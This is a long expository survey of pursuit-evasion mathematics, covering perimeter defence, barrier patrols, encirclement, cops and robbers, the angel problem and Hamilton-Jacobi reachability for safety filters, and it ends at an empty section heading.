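Suppose two defenders are 200 metres apart and half as fast as the attacker, which starts directly in front of the midpoint between them. If the attacker starts 200 metres out, all three can reach the midpoint at the same time, because each defender runs 100 metres while the attacker runs 200. If it starts closer, the defenders have to fall back as they close the gap and meet it behind their original line. This works only if the attacker starts at least about 173 metres out, and at that distance they meet it 58 metres behind the line. If the target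 is less than 58 metres behind the line, the defenders have less room to fall back, so the attacker can reach it from further out.

Defenders can also fail by falling back too readily. Fu and Liu simulated defenders whose only objective was to keep the attacker from passing between them. These defenders succeeded, but they retreated so far that the attacker entered the target anyway.

When defenders surround the target, Fu and Liu apply this calculation to each neighbouring pair and combine the attacker's winning regions. This does not settle whether the attacker could feint toward one gap, draw two defenders together and then use the wider gap next to it. Surrounding the attacker is a different task, with its own requirements for the number of pursuers.

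### Patrols that do not react

Sometimes the defenders cannot see the attacker until it is within reach, but they can still form a line of patrols and move along it so that each patrol covers more ground. The Allies did this with ships and aircraft in the Strait of Gibraltar during the Second World War to stop German submarines from entering the Mediterranean. Those submarines had little idea where the patrols were, but modern ones often know. Washburn therefore asks in *Barrier Games* how close together the patrols must be when the intruder can see all of them.

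In this example, an endless line of patrols, spaced S apart, all move to the right at speed V. Each detects anything within a distance r. An intruder with speed U wants to cross the line. The problem is easier from the point of view of someone moving with the patrols, who sees them standing still and the intruder drifting to the left at speed V.

An intruder slower than the patrols cannot overcome the drift, but it can steer at an angle to it. The largest angle it can manage, β, satisfies sin β = U/V. Each patrol therefore has a wedge in front of it where the intruder cannot avoid drifting into the patrol's circle. The sides of the wedge touch the circle and make an angle β with the line of patrols, so its tip is r/sin β, or rV/U, from the patrol. Behind each patrol is a matching wedge that the intruder cannot enter without first passing through the circle. The front wedge of one patrol and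 the rear wedge of the next together take up 2rV/U of the space between them. The intruder can cross if S is at least this large, that is, if S·U ≥ 2rV.

An intruder faster than the patrols can overcome the drift and move in any direction. The wedges disappear and only the circles remain, so it can cross if S ≥ 2r. Both cases fit into one rule. The intruder can get through if

S·U ≥ 2r·max(U, V).

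(The one exception is when U = V and S is exactly 2r. The circles then touch, and the intruder cannot make progress through the point where they meet.)

Washburn's example uses blimps that travel at 10 miles per hour and can detect intruders up to 5 miles away. Against intruders that travel at 5 miles per hour, the blimps can be almost 20 miles apart and still let nobody through, even though their routes are completely predictable. Balloons tied to the ground would have to be no more than 10 miles apart, so one blimp can replace about two balloons. But if the intruders travel at 20 miles per hour, the blimps also have to be within 10 miles of each other. The blimps' speed, V, no longer affects the required spacing, so moving doesn't help once the intruder is faster. Washburn also finds that a faster intruder can get through any gap in a ring of patrols circling a protected area.

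A patrol that looks perfect against a blind intruder may be useless against one that can see. Koopman's wartime formula, which Washburn quotes, gives the probability of detecting a blind intruder as

(2r/S)·√(1 + V²/U²),

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. Take patrols with a speed of 5 miles per hour and a reach of 5 miles, 11 miles apart, and an intruder at 10 miles per hour. The formula gives certain detection. Yet there is a gap of a mile between the circles, and an intruder that can see it can keep level with it while crossing.

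Reversing direction at unpredictable times does not help the patrols either, if their spacing leaves a gap and the intruder is patient. If a reversal puts the intruder in danger, it can retrace its steps, because the patrols are now retracing theirs, and try again later. For patrols with speed 5, reach 1 and spacing 4, Washburn calculates that an intruder with speed 4 needs at most 11 units of time on average to get across. The calculation assumes that the patrols cannot see the intruder, since otherwise they could copy its movements.

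In a channel with walls, moving helps a slower patrol, but only slightly. A single patrol that goes back and forth has to return to each wall before an intruder can slip past along it. Washburn shows that the widest channel it can close this way is r·√(4 + V²/U²), compared with 2r if it stands still. Against an intruder twice as fast, moving lets the patrol close a channel about 3 per cent wider.

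### Defenders that react

Movement helps defenders much more when they can see the attacker and respond. In *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder*, Otte and Groß (2026) study n defenders on a closed perimeter. Each defender covers a length w of the perimeter and moves at speed v. The attacker moves at a higher speed u and starts right next to a part that a defender covers.

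The attacker runs along the perimeter, looking for an opening. The defender in front of it runs the same way but gradually falls behind, and can cover it for a time w/(u − v). Meanwhile the other defenders run round in the opposite direction. The next one is therefore approaching at a relative speed of 2v, and it arrives in time if the gap was no longer than 2vw/(u − v). There are n − 1 such gaps when the attacker is at a point where two covered stretches meet. The longest perimeter that the defenders can hold is then

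nw + (n − 1)·2vw/(u − v).

If each blimp covers 10 miles of perimeter and travels at 10 miles per hour, and the attacker travels at 20, a blimp that follows the attacker can keep it covered for an hour. In that time, it and the next blimp can close a 20-mile gap between them. Four blimps that react this way can defend a perimeter of 100 miles, compared with 40 if they stand still or patrol without reacting. If the blimps traveled at 18 miles per hour, they could defend 580 miles. A single blimp can defend only 10 miles at either speed, because no other blimp can take over.

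These figures are for defenders who start in the best positions and react instantly. They also don't account for the shape of the perimeter. A round perimeter would help the defenders, because an attacker some way outside it would have further to run than they would.

*The Role of Heterogeneity in Autonomous Perimeter Defense Problems* (Adler, Mickelin and colleagues, 2022) considers attacks that can come anywhere on a perimeter of length 1. One attack hits in each unit of time, and a defender has to be at that exact point to stop it. The defenders' success depends on how far they can travel between attacks, and the attacker's own speed plays no part. Adler and colleagues simulated random attacks, with every time and place known to the defenders in advance, and counted how many defenders it took to stop them all. Increasing the number of defenders helped more than increasing their speed in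 the same proportion. In the longer sequences of attacks, doubling the defenders' speed reduced the number needed beyond the first by only about a quarter.

For two defenders, they also prove exactly when a perfect defence exists. Let the speeds be v₁ and v₂, with v₁ at least as large as v₂. The defenders can stop every possible sequence of attacks if and only if

v₁ ≥ 1/2 or v₁ + 3v₂ ≥ 1.

A defender with a speed of 1/2 can reach any point on the loop in time on its own. If neither defender is that fast, they have to stay at least 2v₂ apart. When the next attack is within the slower one's range, the slower one goes to meet it and the faster one makes the same movement, so the distance between them stays the same. Otherwise the faster one meets the attack, and the slower one moves to whichever end of its range is at least 2v₂ from that point. If v₁ + 3v₂ ≥ 1, they can then reach every point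 on the loop between them in the next step, so one step's notice is enough.

Just below the threshold, two defenders with speeds of 0.24 can always keep 96 per cent of the loop within range, so they stop about 96 per cent of attacks at random places. The defence would therefore look very good in a test with random attacks, but an adversary that chooses the places can be sure of getting through within six attacks, even if the defenders know the whole sequence in advance.

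## When slower pursuers can track or contain a faster adversary

A defender that must keep a faster adversary in sight or stop it from escaping has no obvious place to wait, unlike one guarding a fixed target.

### How long one tracker can keep a target in view

The limit on how long a slower tracker can watch a target on a straight course comes from comparing the distances they travel. Let the tracker have a sensing range of ρ and a top speed of v, and the target a higher speed of V. If the target is in view at two moments a time T apart, it has moved a distance VT between them. The tracker was within ρ of the target both times, so it must have moved at least VT − 2ρ. But it cannot have moved more than vT. Therefore VT − 2ρ ≤ vT, or

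T ≤ 2ρ / (V − v).

If the range is 1 kilometre, the target moves at 100 metres per second and the tracker moves at 80, the limit is 2,000/20 = 100 seconds. This limit holds whatever path the tracker takes, even if the target does not know where the tracker is.

A target that can see the tracker and turn at will does better by running directly away from it, which takes the target out of view within 50 seconds.

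Several trackers can take turns, but each can watch a straight run for at most 100 seconds. Ten trackers can therefore watch for at most 1,000 seconds, in which the target covers 100 kilometres. A tracker that starts in the right place can keep the target in view for up to 10 kilometres of the route, compared with 2 if it stood still. On an open plane, no finite team of slower trackers can keep such a target in view for ever.

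Agility makes up for some of a pursuer's lack of speed. It lets the suicidal pedestrian catch a faster evader from some starting positions. But a tracker has to keep up with its target, not just catch it once, so agility only delays the target's escape. *Semi-Explicit Solutions to the Prying-Pedestrian Surveillance-Evasion Differential Game* (Braun, Coutinho and colleagues, 2026) returns to the game from *Prying Pedestrian Surveillance-Evasion*, in which an agile tracker follows a faster target that has a minimum turning radius.

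A target at least twice as fast as the tracker does best by turning as sharply as it can, away from the side the tracker is on, until the tracker is directly behind it, and then running straight. The tracker works out where the turn will end and heads straight for that point.

In one example, a target moves at 100 metres per second and has a turning radius of 500 metres. The tracker moves at 40 metres per second, has a sensing range of 1 kilometre, and starts 500 metres directly ahead of the target. The target turns through a quarter of a circle in 7.9 seconds, which leaves the tracker 186 metres behind it. The target then needs another 13.6 seconds to get out of range, for a total of 21.4 seconds. A target that could reverse instantly would need 8.3 seconds, so the wide turn more than doubles the time in view. A target that could not turn at all would need 25 seconds.

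At some speed ratios, the target does best to line up with the tracker and pass straight through the tracker's position. Braun and colleagues also point out that an agile tracker can copy any path open to a less agile one of the same speed, so the agile tracker's times are upper limits for the less agile one.

### Escape from a circular region

A pursuer that only has to keep an evader inside a given area can wait at the edge. *Escape from an Orbiting Pursuer with a Nonzero Capture Radius* (Mora, Casbeer and colleagues, 2023) describes an evader that starts inside a circle and a pursuer that moves along the rim, catching anything within a distance r. Unlike the rower on the lake, this evader is faster than its pursuer. Mora and colleagues note that it can always escape a single pursuer if it is free to choose its heading.

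The evader can escape by running directly away from the pursuer's starting position. Suppose the evader's speed is 1 and the pursuer's is ν < 1. After time t, the evader is t further from that starting position and the pursuer is at most νt from it, so the gap between them has grown by at least (1 − ν)t. The evader therefore never comes within reach, and its straight path eventually crosses the rim. The same argument works if the pursuer can leave the rim, and for an area of any shape, as long as there are no walls.

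The pursuer can still close off part of the rim. Suppose the circle has a radius of 100 metres, the evader starts at the centre, and the pursuer is half as fast with a reach of 50 metres. While the evader runs to the rim, the pursuer can move 50 metres along it, or about 29 degrees, and its reach extends another 29 degrees. Since the pursuer can go in either direction, it closes off about 115 degrees of the rim to an evader that picks an exit and runs straight there. The evader can escape through the other 245 degrees. If the evader starts away from the centre, the pursuer can sometimes cover exits further round, because it can catch the evader before the evader reaches the rim.

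Four such pursuers, evenly spaced, would cover every straight run from the centre. But the evader can change course on the way.

### Surrounding a faster evader in the open

How many slower pursuers does it take to surround a faster evader on an open plane? Suppose first that a pursuer has to touch the evader to catch it. It can then cover only the headings that pass through its Apollonius circle. The circle's radius is ν times the distance from the evader to its centre, so each pursuer covers the headings within arcsin ν on either side of the line between them. To cover all the headings takes at least

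n = 180° / arcsin ν

pursuers, rounded up. This comes to 3 for ν = 0.9, 4 for ν = 0.8, 6 for ν = 0.5 and 32 for ν = 0.1. With fewer, there is always a heading that no pursuer covers, and the evader can follow it for ever.

Having enough pursuers does not guarantee capture, because the evader's movement can break up their ring. According to *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader*, Ramana and Kothari proved that pursuers cannot catch the evader from what they call a perfectly encircled formation.

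A gap can open even when the pursuers initially cover every heading. Suppose six pursuers, each half as fast as the evader (ν = 0.5), surround it at 12, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 o'clock. Each covers one hour on either side, so every heading is just covered. The evader runs towards 1 o'clock, which keeps the pursuers at 12 and 2 fully occupied. The pursuer at 4 o'clock is at right angles to the run, so it would have to match the evader's speed to stay at 4 o'clock as seen by the evader. It can't, so it slips back towards 5 and uncovers the headings just past 3 o'clock. The evader turns that way, and no pursuer can intercept it. If the pursuer at 2 o'clock had moved over to help, it would have left 1 o'clock open instead.

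Extra pursuers give the ring some slack, but Chernousko proved that a faster evader can avoid any number of slower pursuers if they have to touch it. The evader can pass a pursuer at any distance above zero. If it runs at 10 metres per second and the pursuer at 5, it can circle the pursuer at a relative speed of at least 5 metres per second. At a distance of 1 millimetre, half a circle takes at most 0.63 milliseconds, and the other pursuers can move only about 3 millimetres in that time. Passing ten times closer takes a tenth of the time, so the others can move only a tenth as far. A full proof also has to deal with pursuers that bunch together.

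Patra, Surve and colleagues (2026), in *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies*, give an exact condition for keeping the evader inside the polygon that has the pursuers at its corners. The critical moment is when the evader arrives at one side of the polygon. The pursuers at the two ends then have to move that side outwards at least as fast as the evader can run. Let their speeds be v₁ and v₂, and their distances from the evader a₁ and a₂. If both run straight outwards, the side moves at the evader's position with a speed of

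(v₁a₂ + v₂a₁) / (a₁ + a₂).

The side's outward speed is a weighted average of the two pursuers' speeds, so it cannot equal the evader's speed if both pursuers are slower. If the evader moves at 10 metres per second and the pursuers at 8, the side can move outwards at no more than 8, and the evader gets through. All the pursuers are then behind it, and it can outrun them. Patra and colleagues guarantee capture only for evaders that are slower than the pursuers.

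### What a positive reach changes

If each pursuer can catch the evader within a distance r, the evader can no longer slip past at an arbitrarily small distance. Pursuers who form a ring around the evader, spaced less than 2r apart, can therefore stop it from escaping, however fast it is. They can then move inwards. The gaps between them shrink as the ring does, so the evader stays trapped until a pursuer catches it.

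The number of pursuers needed now depends on the size of the ring instead of the speed ratio. A ring of evenly spaced pursuers with radius R needs more than 180°/arcsin(r/R) pursuers, where r is each pursuer's reach. With a reach of 1 metre, a ring needs 32 pursuers if its radius is 10 metres and 315 if its radius is 100 metres.

*Cooperative Pursuit* gives such a guarantee if the evader starts inside the ring and neighbouring pursuers stay within 2rν of each other, where r is a pursuer's reach and ν is its speed divided by the evader's. A free evader is at least r from any two neighbouring pursuers, so the angle between them, measured from the evader, is at most 2·arcsin ν, and together they cover every heading between them. In the paper's example, twelve pursuers with ν = 0.95 and a reach of 3.1 surround an evader in a ring of radius 10. Containment alone requires a spacing of only 2r,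 at which neighbouring pursuers' reaches meet. At ν = 0.5, the stricter spacing doubles the number of pursuers needed.

Claims that slower pursuers can catch a faster evader therefore do not contradict Chernousko's proof. His pursuers have no reach, whereas the twelve in the example start as a closed fence. Other authors restrict the evader's movements, as Fu and Liu do in their gap game by requiring it to pass between two particular pursuers.

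Some of the claims rest on simulations against one kind of evader. *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader* also simulates a chase in which three pursuers, with ν = 0.9 and a reach of 1, start between 23 and 55 units from the evader and catch it. The evader follows a fixed rule, steering mainly away from the nearest pursuers. The paper's proof that scattered pursuers can close the gaps between them covers only a stationary evader. When ν is 0.8, the three pursuers cannot cover every heading, and the simulated evader escapes.

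### Cops and a fast robber on a network

On a network, the evader can no longer slip past a pursuer at a tiny distance, because the routes are limited. In the game of cops and robbers, the players stand on points joined by links. The cops choose their starting positions, then the robber chooses his, and the two sides take turns, cops first. Everyone can see everyone else. On each turn, a cop can move along one link and a robber of speed s can move along up to s links, but the robber cannot pass through a point where a cop is standing. The cops win if one of them lands on the robber.

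*Variations on Cops and Robbers* (Frieze, Krivelevich and Loh, 2010) gives an example in which doubling the robber's speed greatly changes the number of cops needed. There are n towns, with a road between every two towns and one stopping place halfway along each road. If the robber moves at the same speed as the cops, two cops are enough. They start in two towns. If the robber is in a third town, one cop moves to the stopping place next to him, which forces him out onto another road. That cop follows him into the town he has just left, while the second cop sets off towards the town at the other end of the robber's road, so a cop is one step away wherever he goes next.

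At speed 2, the robber can get from one town to another in a single turn. A cop at a stopping place threatens the two towns at either end of the road, and a cop in a town threatens only that town, so fewer than n/2 cops always leave at least one of the n towns unthreatened. The robber waits in an unthreatened town until a cop comes next to it, then runs to another unthreatened town. The stopping place on the way must be empty, because a cop there would threaten the town the robber is heading for. The robber can repeat this forever and never be caught.

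Half as many cops as towns, rounded up, can threaten every town from the start, so the robber has to begin at a stopping place. Two cops then move to the towns on either side of it. With 100 towns, the network has 5,050 points, and the number of cops rises from 2 to 50. In general, the number of cops rises from 2 to the order of the square root of the number of points.

Other networks are worse for the cops. Frieze and colleagues prove that for any speed s above 2, some networks with N points require at least N^(1 − 1/(s − 2)) cops, once N is large enough. Kinnersley and Townsend (2021), in *Catching an Infinitely Fast Robber on a Grid*, report that Alon and Mehrabian later raised this bound to the order of N^(s/(s + 1)). The exponent is 2/3 at speed 2 and 0.9 at speed 9. If the robber has no speed limit, Frieze and colleagues prove that some networks require at least one cop for every 640,000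 points, however large the network is. For any fixed speed, they prove that the share of points the cops have to occupy falls towards zero as networks grow.

### The same chase on a square grid

A square grid is closer to open ground. On an n × n grid, two cops can catch a robber who moves at their own speed, however large the grid. With n cops, they can catch a robber of any speed by lining up along one edge and advancing across the grid together. Kinnersley and Townsend show that the minimum number of cops needed to catch a robber with no speed limit is exactly n − 1 if n is odd and at least 3, and either n − 1 or n if n is even.

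Against a robber with a speed limit, the line of cops can be narrower than the grid. In *Catching a Fast Robber on the Grid* (Balister, Bollobás and colleagues, 2015), the line moves sideways to stay in front of the robber and steps forward whenever he is near its centre. A robber of speed 2 gains one column per turn on the line when he runs for its end. If the line covers two-thirds of a grid n columns wide, he needs about n/3 turns to get from its centre to its end. By then the line has shifted n/3 columns, enough for its end to reach the wall. On a grid 300 squares wide, this strategy takes 205 cops instead of 300.

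It is hard to determine whether far fewer cops would be enough. Balister and colleagues proved that the number needed grows with the grid faster than any power of log n, but their proof requires a robber 10²⁵ times as fast as the cops. They conjecture that the true number is close to n for a fast enough robber.

*A Covering Pursuit Game* (Gillott, 2025) narrows the range for the number of cops needed against a robber of speed 2 on a grid that also allows diagonal moves. For a large enough grid width n, on the order of n^0.999 cops are enough, and the robber can evade on the order of n^0.03 cops. These bounds mean little at practical sizes. If we ignore constant factors, n^0.999 is half of n only when n has more than 300 digits, and n^0.03 is about 1.5 for a grid a million squares wide.

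Gillott first uses his method in a game where the cops have to track the robber, meaning that some cop must be standing on him after each of their turns. He divides the grid into 225 blocks and puts a team of cops in all but one. When the robber approaches the empty block, every team along a route from there to the opposite corner moves one block toward the empty one. Each team moves only a short way, but the gap moves across the grid much faster than any cop could. Each team then uses the same method inside its own block, which removes the need for a few more cops.

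Tracking the robber continuously takes many more cops than catching him once. On a single row of n squares, a robber of speed 2 can run from one end to the other. No cop can be on his square twice during the run, so each of its n/2 turns requires a different cop. n/2 cops are also enough, since each can cover two neighbouring squares. On an n × n grid, Gillott shows that tracking takes between about n^1.357 and n^1.999 cops, whereas n cops are always enough to catch the robber.

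### Containment by blocking

A slow defender might also contain its adversary with obstacles. *The Angel Problem* (Conway, 1996) describes a game in which the defender, a devil, can destroy any one square of an infinite chessboard per turn, however far away. The adversary, an angel of power p, can fly over destroyed squares to land on any remaining square within p moves of a chess king. The devil wins if the angel has nowhere to land, and the angel wins if it can keep moving forever.

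Berlekamp showed that the devil can trap an angel of power 1, which moves like a king, on any board of at least 32 × 33 squares. Whether the devil can trap a more powerful angel remained an open question for decades, even for an angel of power 1,000. Conway offered $100 for a proof that a sufficiently powerful angel can escape and $1,000 for a proof that the devil can always trap it. He thought the main difficulty was that the devil cannot make a mistake, since every square it destroys can only hinder the angel.

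Many natural strategies for the angel fail. One is to score each position by how close the destroyed squares are and move to the best-scoring one. If the score depends mostly on nearby squares, the devil builds a huge horseshoe-shaped trap far to the north, then drives the angel into the trap by repeatedly destroying the square just south of the angel.

An angel that moves at least one row north every turn also loses, whatever its power. With power 2, it can shift at most two columns for each row it climbs. The devil picks a row a large distance H north of the angel. The angel can reach a stretch of that row about 4H squares long, and it needs at least H/4 turns to get halfway there. In that time, the devil can destroy one in every 16 squares of the stretch. The angel can now reach only half as much of the row, so in the next H/8 turns the devil can destroy a second square out of every 16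 in the part that remains. After 16 rounds, the devil has destroyed every square of the row that the angel can still reach. The devil then does the same to the next row, which makes the wall too thick to jump. The wall has to be billions of rows away for this to work, which is possible because the board is infinite.

Four mathematicians independently solved the angel problem at about the same time. Bowditch proved that an angel of power 4 can escape, Gács proved it for some much larger power, and Kloster and Máthé each proved it for power 2. An angel of power 1 loses, so 2 is the lowest power that lets an angel escape.

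The first step of Máthé's (2007) proof in *The Angel of power 2 wins* replaces the devil with a "nice" devil that never destroys a square where the angel has been or could have jumped earlier. Máthé shows that if an ordinary devil can trap the angel in some region, a nice devil can too, even with this restriction. The nice devil ignores every unnecessary detour in the angel's journey and replies as the ordinary devil would to the shortened journey. If that reply would destroy a forbidden square, the nice devil does nothing. If the angel could escape the region against the nice devil, the shortened journey would also let it escape against the ordinary devil, contradicting the assumption that the ordinary devil can trap it.

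In the second step, the angel beats the nice devil by treating the board as a maze. It imagines that all the squares west of its starting column are already gone, which can only help the devil. These missing squares form a wall. The angel puts its left hand on the wall and runs north, following the outline of any squares the devil adds to it. The danger is that the devil might build a wall that leads the angel back to where it started.

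A simple count rules this out for a powerful angel. An angel of power 11 runs past at least 11 sides of squares per turn, so after t turns it has passed at least 11t. The devil has destroyed at most t squares, which have at most 4t sides in total. At least 7t of the sides the angel passed must therefore belong to the original wall, where it only runs north. The devil's squares can have led it back south by at most t rows, so it is at least 6t rows north of its start, and this distance grows without limit.

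For power 2, the same count fails, because the angel may pass only 2 sides per turn while each new square has 4. But squares joined into a wall share sides, so a connected group of m squares has at most 2m + 2 outer sides. The devil has to join them along their sides, because the angel can pass diagonally between two squares that touch only at a corner. The devil can therefore add only about two sides of useful wall per turn, while the angel runs past at least two. Máthé's more careful count shows that this is just enough to stop the wall from ever leading the angel back.

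## Computing the winning side with Hamilton-Jacobi equations

Each guarantee so far came from a construction that suits one game, such as a circle, an unwinding string or a count of sides. Most games have no such construction, so engineers compute the winning regions numerically, using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the method turns a game of kind, in which the defender either fails or doesn't, into a game of degree, which measures how close the defender comes to failing.

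### The value of a state

Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance between the players minus the capture radius. It is positive while the defender is safe and zero or negative once the defender has failed. The value V(x, T) is the smallest margin over the next T seconds when both sides play optimally, with the defender trying to maximize this minimum and the adversary trying to reduce it.

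If V is 12 metres, the defender can guarantee that its margin never drops below 12 metres during that time. If V is zero or less, the adversary can force a failure. The states with V ≤ 0 make up the unsafe set, which never shrinks as T increases.

### Building the equation from one short step

In a game of no length, V(x, 0) is just the present margin g(x). Suppose we know V for games of T seconds and want it for games that last a short time δ longer. The smallest margin in the longer game is either the present one or the smallest one still to come, so

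V(x, T + δ) = min{ g(x), max over defender of min over adversary of V(next state, T) }.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) work with this rule directly in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. To get an equation from the rule, let f be the velocity of the state, which depends on both players' moves. In a short step the state moves by δ·f, and V changes by about δ·∇V·f. The gradient ∇V lists the slope of V in each state variable, and ∇V·f is the sum of each slope times its variable's rate of change. Let H be the highest rate of change of V that the defender can guarantee. To compute H, take the minimum of ∇V·f over the adversary's moves for each defender move, then take the maximum of those minimums over the defender's moves.

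If V equals g(x), the present moment is the worst one so far. The new value is then V + δH if H is negative, and V if it is not. If V is less than g(x), the worst moment is still ahead, and the new value is V + δH. H cannot be positive in this case, because a longer game never raises the smallest margin. Both cases therefore give V + δ·min{0, H}. Subtracting V and dividing by δ gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

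∂V/∂T = min{ 0, max over defender of min over adversary of ∇V·f }.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the solution of this equation gives exactly the unsafe set. In their proof, the zero corresponds to an extra move that lets the adversary freeze the game. Without this move, a defender that had collided with the adversary but was clear of it when time ran out would count as safe.

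The Hamilton-Jacobi equation can also be used to check solutions found by geometry. *Justification of the geometric solution of a target defense game* (Fu and Liu, 2023) does this, but only for defenders faster than the attacker.

### Who reacts to whom

The order of the maximum and minimum matters because it makes the defender choose its current move first and lets the adversary reply. The adversary therefore knows this move, which perfect information does not include, but not the defender's later moves. Mitchell and colleagues give the adversary this advantage on purpose, so that any resulting error makes the unsafe set too large rather than too small.

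Under Isaacs's condition, the maximum of the minimum equals the minimum of the maximum, so the order makes no difference. The condition holds when f is the sum of a part that only the defender controls and a part that only the adversary controls, as in a chase where each player steers itself. CMU Intent Lab, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the defender needs to know only the state when the condition holds.

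The condition can fail when the two moves interact. Suppose each side picks +1 or −1, and the margin changes at a rate equal to the product of the two numbers. Whoever picks second, after seeing the other's number, decides whether the margin rises or falls. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) therefore defines two values, one for each order. If one value is positive and the other negative at a given state, the winner depends on which side sees the other's move before choosing.

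### Why the solution may have kinks

V often has kinks, where its slope changes abruptly and ∇V does not exist. Kinks can appear even when g and f are smooth. Ignoring these points would allow false solutions.

The problem arises, for example, in a corridor 2 metres wide, where the distance to the nearer wall has a slope of 1 up to the middle and −1 after it. This distance is zero at both walls and solves the equation "the size of the slope is 1" everywhere except at the kink in the middle. A sawtooth with a hundred small teeth also solves the equation except at its kinks, with the same values at the walls.

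Mathematicians exclude the sawtooth by testing each kink with smooth curves that touch it from above or below. In the corridor, a curve touching from above must have a slope of size at most 1, and one touching from below must have a slope of size at least 1. The peak in the middle meets both conditions, but a valley between two teeth fails the second because a flat line can touch it from below. The function that passes the test everywhere is called the viscosity solution. The corresponding test for the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation leaves only one solution, which is the value of the game.

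### The open-plane chase again

Let x be the position of the defender relative to the adversary, so that the margin is |x| − r. This margin grows by 1 metre for each metre that the defender runs directly away, and shrinks by 1 metre for each metre that the adversary runs straight at it. With top speeds v_D for the defender and v_A for the adversary, H is therefore v_D − v_A. If the adversary is faster, the solution is

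V = |x| − r − (v_A − v_D)·T.

The unsafe set is a disc around the adversary with radius r + (v_A − v_D)·T, which grows without limit as T increases. Setting V to zero and solving for T gives the capture time from the baseline chase. If the adversary moves at 10 metres per second, the defender moves at 8, and the reach is 5 metres, the radius is 25 metres after 10 seconds and more than 7 kilometres after an hour.

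If the adversary is no faster than the defender, H is zero or positive, and the equation gives ∂V/∂T = 0. So V stays at |x| − r, and the unsafe set never grows beyond the capture disc.

For a faster adversary, the formula needs a correction when the players start very close together. It eventually gives V less than −r, which would mean a negative distance between them, so the true value stops at −r. The test for kinks gives the same answer, because the formula's sharp valley at x = 0 fails the test.

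### A test at the edge of failure

The equation also gives a local test for when avoidance is impossible. At a point on the edge of the failure region, calculate

max over defender of min over adversary of ∇g·f.

If the result is negative, the adversary can force failure from every state close enough to that point. In the homicidal chauffeur game, it is negative exactly on the usable part of the capture circle.

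The unsafe set never grows if the defender can keep the rate at zero or above all along the edge and just outside it. A positive result at only one point does not guarantee safety, because the adversary may be able to push the state to a worse point. The same test, with ∇V in place of ∇g, shows where an unsafe set that has already grown will grow further. In the chauffeur game, the unsafe set spreads from the usable part. It stops at the barrier if the car's reach is small enough, and otherwise covers the whole plane.

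### Two computed games

Mitchell and colleagues tested their method on two aircraft, each with a fixed speed and a limited turning rate. One tries to come within a set distance of the other. Only their relative position and heading matter, so the state has three variables. When the aircraft are identical, geometry gives the exact answer, so the researchers checked the computed surface against about 240,000 exact points. The average error was less than 3 per cent of the grid spacing, and the largest was about one grid spacing.

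They then applied the method to air traffic over northern California and Nevada, where controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart. For each pair, they treated each aircraft in turn as the pursuer and looked up whether the pursuer was inside the other's unsafe set. In about 1,600 examples, the method caught all potential conflicts and raised three false alarms.

Real pilots do not try to collide, so the worst-case assumption makes this test cautious. But Mitchell and colleagues designed the numerical scheme to be as accurate as possible rather than cautious, and its errors can go in either direction. A state just outside the computed unsafe set may therefore be inside the true one.

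In a reach-avoid game, the adversary has to reach a target without being stopped. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, solved such a game for two aircraft that had to meet their schedules in wind without colliding. Fisac and colleagues extended the Hamilton-Jacobi equation to moving targets and obstacles. The extended equation has to track both the attacker's distance from the target and whether the attacker has broken a rule on the way.

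Even a faster defender can't guarantee safety from some starting positions. In one example, the defender has a speed of 3 and a reach of 0.1 but can move only along a vertical line, while the attacker has a speed of 2 and can move around a square area. The target moves up at a speed of 1.5, and an obstacle in the middle grows downwards. A defender that starts near the bottom can close the gap below the obstacle but not the one above it, and a defender that starts near the top can close only the upper gap.

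The computation took about 3 minutes on a grid with 51 points in each of three dimensions. An older method, which treats time as a fourth dimension, took about 1 hour and 50 minutes with 45 points in each of the four dimensions. The older method used 31 times as many points and took about 37 times as long.

### From a value to a safety filter

A safety filter uses V to decide when to take control. While V is well above zero, the system can take any action. When V gets close to zero, the filter replaces the system's action with the one that maximises the guaranteed rate of change of V, ∇V·f. If V is exact, this keeps the system out of the failure region whatever the adversary does.

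Suppose the defender from the chase, which moves at 8 metres per second against the adversary's 10, is 100 metres from the adversary, and help will arrive in 30 seconds. V is 100 − 5 − 2 × 30 = 35 metres, so the defender has some time to finish a job before it runs. While the defender stands still, the adversary closes in at 10 metres per second instead of 2. This reduces V by 8 metres per second, so the defender can stay for nearly 4.4 seconds before the filter has to make it run.

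Bansal and colleagues describe a small drone that learned to fly by trial and error under such a filter without crashing. The filter also took over when new observations cast doubt on its model of the drone. In one experiment, it moved the drone away from a strong disturbance.

### The cost of extra dimensions

The usual way to solve the equation is to store V at every point of a grid and update it in small time steps. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per point. A common model of a drone has thirteen variables, which would need 10²⁶ points. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work comfortably with up to three variables, while four or five were slow but feasible. Computers have improved greatly since then, but at this resolution each additional variable multiplies the memory needed by 100.

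Some systems split into smaller parts that a computer can solve separately. Bansal and colleagues report exact results from this approach for a ten-variable model of a drone close to hovering. When a system can't be split exactly, treating some variables as if an adversary controlled them can still give a safe but pessimistic answer.

One can also avoid solving the full equation by making one side commit to its route in advance. In *Efficient Algorithms for Open-Loop Reach-Avoid Games*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues look for a route on which the attacker reaches every point before any defender can catch it there. If such a route leads to the target, the attacker is sure to win, even if the defenders know the route.

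The test used a 400 × 400 map of the Berkeley campus, with buildings as obstacles and vegetation that slowed the players down. One attacker was twice as fast as the two defenders and the other was three times as fast, and both had guaranteed routes to the target. The computation took less than half a second, whereas a grid of the joint positions of all four players would have about 6.6 × 10²⁰ points. An attacker without a guaranteed route may still be able to win by reacting to the defenders, so the lack of such a route does not prove that the defenders are safe.

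Zhou and colleagues also calculate where a slow defender should stand to obstruct attackers the most. In their example, a defender with a speed of 0.25 faces attackers with speeds of 0.9 and 0.8. The defender can guarantee that the attackers do not reach the target before a certain time, but not that they never reach it.

### Learned values and their errors

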